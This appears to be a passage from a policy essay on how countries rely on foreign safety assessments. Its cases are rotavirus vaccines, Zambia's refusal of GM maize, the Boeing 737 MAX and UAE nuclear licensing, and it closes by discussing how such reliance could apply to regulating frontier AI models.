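RotaShield eventually got an African trial. According to the National Agricultural Library, the US National Institutes of Health licensed it to a small company, and the licence later passed to a non-profit foundation. *Efficacy, immunogenicity, and safety of two doses of a tetravalent rotavirus vaccine* (Armah, Kapikian and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in which 998 newborns in rural Ghana received either RotaShield or a placebo. The vaccine prevented about 61 percent of rotavirus illness. By then other rotavirus vaccines were on the market.

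Governments handled the next vaccines differently. The WHO had asked GlaxoSmithKline to develop Rotarix for rich and poor countries in parallel, and in 2004 Mexico licensed it before either the United States or the EU. Later studies found that Rotarix also caused intussusception, in about 1 in 51,000 vaccinated infants in Mexico and 1 in 68,000 in Brazil. But the same research estimated that it had prevented 80,000 hospitalisations and 1,300 deaths in the two countries, and both kept using it.

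But local evidence took time to collect. The WHO waited for African and Asian trials before recommending rotavirus vaccines for all children in 2009, three years after the United States licensed RotaTeq. The trials usefully showed that the vaccines were less effective there than in rich countries, but even a vaccine that gave half the protection would have saved many lives if children had received it from 2006.

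### Zambia's refusal of genetically modified maize

Critics of RotaShield's withdrawal thought poor countries had inherited too much caution from the United States. For genetically modified (GM) crops, the supposed source of the caution was Europe.

In 2002, drought and poor harvests left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified (GM), which Americans had been eating for years. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe accepted similar shipments on condition that the grain was milled, so that farmers could not plant it. President Levy Mwanawasa's government in Zambia refused the maize even if it was milled. The UN's food agency had to remove GM grain already in the country and look for other supplies, though the mass starvation some had predicted did not happen.

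In *Starved for Science* (2008), the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that African governments had adopted Europe's precautionary approach to GM crops, with Zambia as a leading example. This approach keeps a product off the market until someone shows that it is safe, even if there is no evidence of harm. It reached Africa through European aid, UN programmes that helped governments draft biosafety laws, campaign groups, trade, and close ties between African and European elites. When he wrote, South Africa was the only African country where farmers could legally plant GM crops.

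In Paarlberg's account, Europeans were cautious about GM crops because they gave up little by refusing them. Their farmers were already productive and their consumers well fed. An African farmer who lost half a harvest to insects or drought might give up much more. Applying European caution in Africa is the same kind of mistake as applying the American view of RotaShield in Ghana, because both assume that going without the product does little harm.

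Zambia's wish to protect its exports may explain part of its refusal of American GM maize, but it cannot explain all of it. If farmers had planted the kernels, GM maize could have spread into local fields, and European supermarkets might have stopped buying Zambian vegetables or meat from animals fed on the maize. Zambia could therefore have refused whole kernels to keep its customers, without adopting Europe's beliefs about safety. This reason is weaker for milled maize, which cannot grow.

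Zambia's government also claimed to have judged the health question for itself. It sent a team of scientists and economists to South Africa, Europe and the United States before confirming its refusal in October 2002. One of its arguments was specific to Zambia, where maize supplied about half of the calories in the national diet and many of those who would eat the aid were malnourished or had HIV. If American safety studies had assumed that a person ate 50 grams of maize a day, they would provide little evidence about the safety of eating 400 grams.

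That argument would have justified more tests at higher intakes. But Zambia had no laboratory to run them and, with people hungry, no time to wait for someone else to do so. The team found no proof of harm, and the WHO and two other UN agencies had said the food was unlikely to harm anyone. The government still refused the maize because nobody had proved it safe, a standard of proof that resembles Europe's.

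Accepting the maize would also have meant relying on an American judgment that it was safe. The FDA generally relied on companies' own data about GM foods and did not require formal approval. Noah Zerbe argued in *Feeding the famine?* (2004) that American aid policy served partly to open markets for biotechnology. Zambians therefore had some reason to be wary of American reassurance, although a commercial motive was not evidence that the maize was unsafe.

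### The Boeing 737 MAX

Zambia could turn away a ship, but aviation regulators need a more cooperative system, because an aircraft may land in a dozen countries in a week and few governments have the resources to examine its whole design. The country where the manufacturer is based certifies the aircraft, and other countries then "validate" the certificate. They usually concentrate on new features and on points where their own rules differ, and accept the rest.

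The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other regulators largely accepted its findings. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

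That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the MAX fleet's 45-year life, or one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the estimate became public only a year later. Foreign regulators that allowed the MAX to fly in the meantime accepted the risk without having seen the estimate.

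An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators then stopped flights in this order:

| Date | Regulators that acted | Position of the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | China, followed by Indonesia | The aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the UK, the EU's aviation agency (EASA) and India, among others | There is no basis for grounding it |
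| 13 March | Canada, followed by the United States | New evidence justifies grounding it |

China's regulator grounded the aircraft before it knew the cause, because two new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months. Grounding an aircraft takes much less expertise than certifying one, so even a small aviation authority could have made the same decision. Canada and the FAA waited for satellite data that showed similar flight paths in the two crashes.

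An international panel with members from nine foreign aviation authorities later reviewed the original certification. It found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had changed the software during development and had not collected all the information about it in one place. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Foreign regulators who thought they were relying on the FAA's assessment of MCAS were largely relying on the manufacturer's.

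EASA would not let the FAA decide alone when the MAX was safe again. It set four conditions: it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, review the aircraft's critical systems more broadly, wait until investigators understood both accidents, and make sure crews had adequate training. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020, and it cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. EASA also let pilots pull a circuit breaker to silence a distracting stall warning, which the FAA did not allow, and temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision landings. Canada and Brazil also did their own reviews, and China's regulator did not approve the changes until December 2021.

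Most countries could not have carried out a review like EASA's. But once EASA had finished, a small state could compare two detailed reviews instead of depending on one. The comparison gives some protection against a mistake or a conflict of interest at the FAA. It would not help if both agencies had relied on the same incomplete documents from Boeing.

The failure in the MAX case was that foreign regulators had too little information to know which part of the FAA's work to recheck. It does not show that accepting foreign certificates was a bad system. Commercial flying had become extraordinarily safe under that system. Having a hundred small agencies repeat the FAA's work would have cost a great deal, and they might all have missed MCAS as well.

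### Nuclear power in the United Arab Emirates

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had no nuclear industry. That September it created a regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), and in December it chose a Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. FANR had to judge a design that its new staff had not helped develop.

The reactors followed the design of Shin-Kori 3 and 4, two units already under construction in South Korea. Korea's nuclear safety institute had reviewed that design, and FANR used its findings where the Emirati plant was the same. FANR could then concentrate on what was different about Barakah, such as the warmer seawater for cooling, the dust and sand, and any Emirati requirement that Korea did not have. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, FANR also asked the applicant what should change at the plant in response.

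FANR issued the construction licence for the first two units in July 2012, about 19 months after receiving the application. It used the Korean review as evidence, but Korea had no authority to license a plant in the UAE. The operator also needed an operating licence before it could start a reactor. The first unit was ready years before its operator had enough trained staff, and FANR granted its operating licence only in February 2020.

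The UAE needed people able to make the decision it had kept for itself. Its nuclear regulator, FANR, hired experienced foreign regulators, including a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as its first director general, and trained Emiratis alongside them. It also invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to review its work. The UAE could afford this as part of a programme whose construction contract alone was worth about $20 billion. A poorer country that wanted to do the same would probably have to share a regulator with its neighbours.

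The Korean evidence also had weaknesses. In 2012 and 2013, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for nuclear parts, and builders had to replace cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4. The reference plant began commercial operation only in December 2016, more than four years after FANR had licensed construction at Barakah. Even a sound design review does not guarantee that factories will make parts to specification, so the UAE still needed its own inspectors.

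### Relying on evidence without copying the conclusion

Medicines regulators call the Emirati approach regulatory reliance. The WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) defines it as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while making one's own decision. The relying authority remains responsible for the result. The guidance distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which a country accepts the foreign decision itself, usually under a formal agreement.

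A health ministry that refused RotaShield because the Americans had stopped using it would have been copying their conclusion. To practise reliance, it would have weighed the American estimate of the vaccine's intussusception risk against the number of its own children who died of rotavirus, and estimated how many sick infants could reach a hospital. It could then have used the same American evidence to justify approving the vaccine.

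The WHO guidance sets out six principles, which work as safeguards:

- **Universality.** Any regulator may use reliance, however rich or experienced it is.
- **Sovereignty of decision-making.** Each authority decides when to rely on others, how far, and in what circumstances.
- **Transparency.** It publishes whom it relies on and why, and the foreign authority makes its reasoning available.
- **Respect for national and regional legal bases.** Reliance has to fit the laws of the country that uses it.
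- **Consistency.** The authority applies the same approach to similar products, so a company cannot pick the weakest foreign approval.
- **Competency.** The authority has enough expertise to understand a foreign assessment and notice where it does not apply.

The guidance also stresses that the product must be the same one the foreign regulator assessed. Small differences can matter a lot, as they did when Boeing changed MCAS after some of the safety work was done.

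Competency is the hardest of the six for a poor country. A ministry that can't evaluate a drug may also be unable to judge someone else's evaluation. But judging an evaluation is less work, and a few specialists can do it if they see the full report. They can check, for example, whether the trial included malnourished children, without running a trial themselves. Reliance also lets them ignore low-risk products and spend their time on the few that could kill people.

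Transparency depends mainly on the foreign regulator. If it publishes only "approved" or "withdrawn", other countries must either copy the decision or assess the product themselves. Jason Schwartz concluded that decision-makers should pay more explicit attention to the qualitative judgments in decisions like the one on RotaShield. An American statement that separated the measured risk from the worry about public confidence would have been much more useful to a minister in Ghana than the decision alone.

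### Where AI differs

A state can rely on a foreign safety assessment only if one exists. California leaves the main judgment about risk to the developer, so a state that trusted California's system would be trusting the developer, much as foreign aviation regulators trusted Boeing without realising it. Public bodies test some frontier models, but their findings are not licences, and they often keep the details confidential.

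There is also no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe from a frontier-AI model. Researchers testing rotavirus vaccines could count bowel obstructions. If none occurs among *n* vaccinated infants, they can be 95 percent confident that the risk is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 vaccinated infants. This is roughly why the Rotarix and RotaTeq trials each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received a placebo. By the same rule, a regulator would need to observe 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 per model.

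Testers can measure proxies for risk, such as how much a model improves a novice's answers to questions about weapons. To estimate the chance of an attack from that result, they have to make assumptions about how many people would try, what materials they could get and whether the police would catch them, all of which vary by country. A dependent state could reasonably accept the foreign measurement and estimate the rest itself, as a health ministry would with a vaccine.

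AI models change so quickly that the WHO's sameness condition is hard to meet. A vaccine or a reactor design stays the same for years, but a developer may update a model several times in the 19 months that FANR took to grant one construction licence. Safety results for one version may not hold for the next, or for the same version once a customer has retrained it or connected it to new tools. A state could instead assess the developer's testing process and require a new report after each major change. It would then have to decide which changes are major, and Boeing's experience with MCAS shows the risk of leaving that decision to the developer.

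AI differs most from these cases in how hard it is to keep out of a country. Zambia could keep maize in a warehouse, regulators could close their airspace to the MAX, and no reactor at Barakah could start without a licence. But people can use an AI model over the internet before any official in their country has heard of it. A government can order a service blocked, but a user with a foreign connection may get around the block, and a downloaded model runs without a connection. Refusing a model also gives less protection than refusing a vaccine, since someone abroad could use the model to attack the country that refused it.

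The developer's home jurisdiction has more control, and RotaShield shows how that can harm other countries. If American authorities made a developer shut down a model that ran only on the developer's servers, a hospital in Ghana that depended on the model would lose it too, even if the risk mattered little there and the benefit was large. If the developer had published the weights, the hospital could keep its copy, but so could anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

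Reliance is therefore most practical where a state already controls whether someone may use the model. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wanted a foreign model to help nurses decide which patients to see first. It could ask for the developer's test results, check that they covered the version nurses would use, and run a smaller test with Swahili speakers and local diseases. It could approve the model for six months and require a new decision after any major update. The ministry would not have to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Its decision also would not stop patients from using the same model on their phones.
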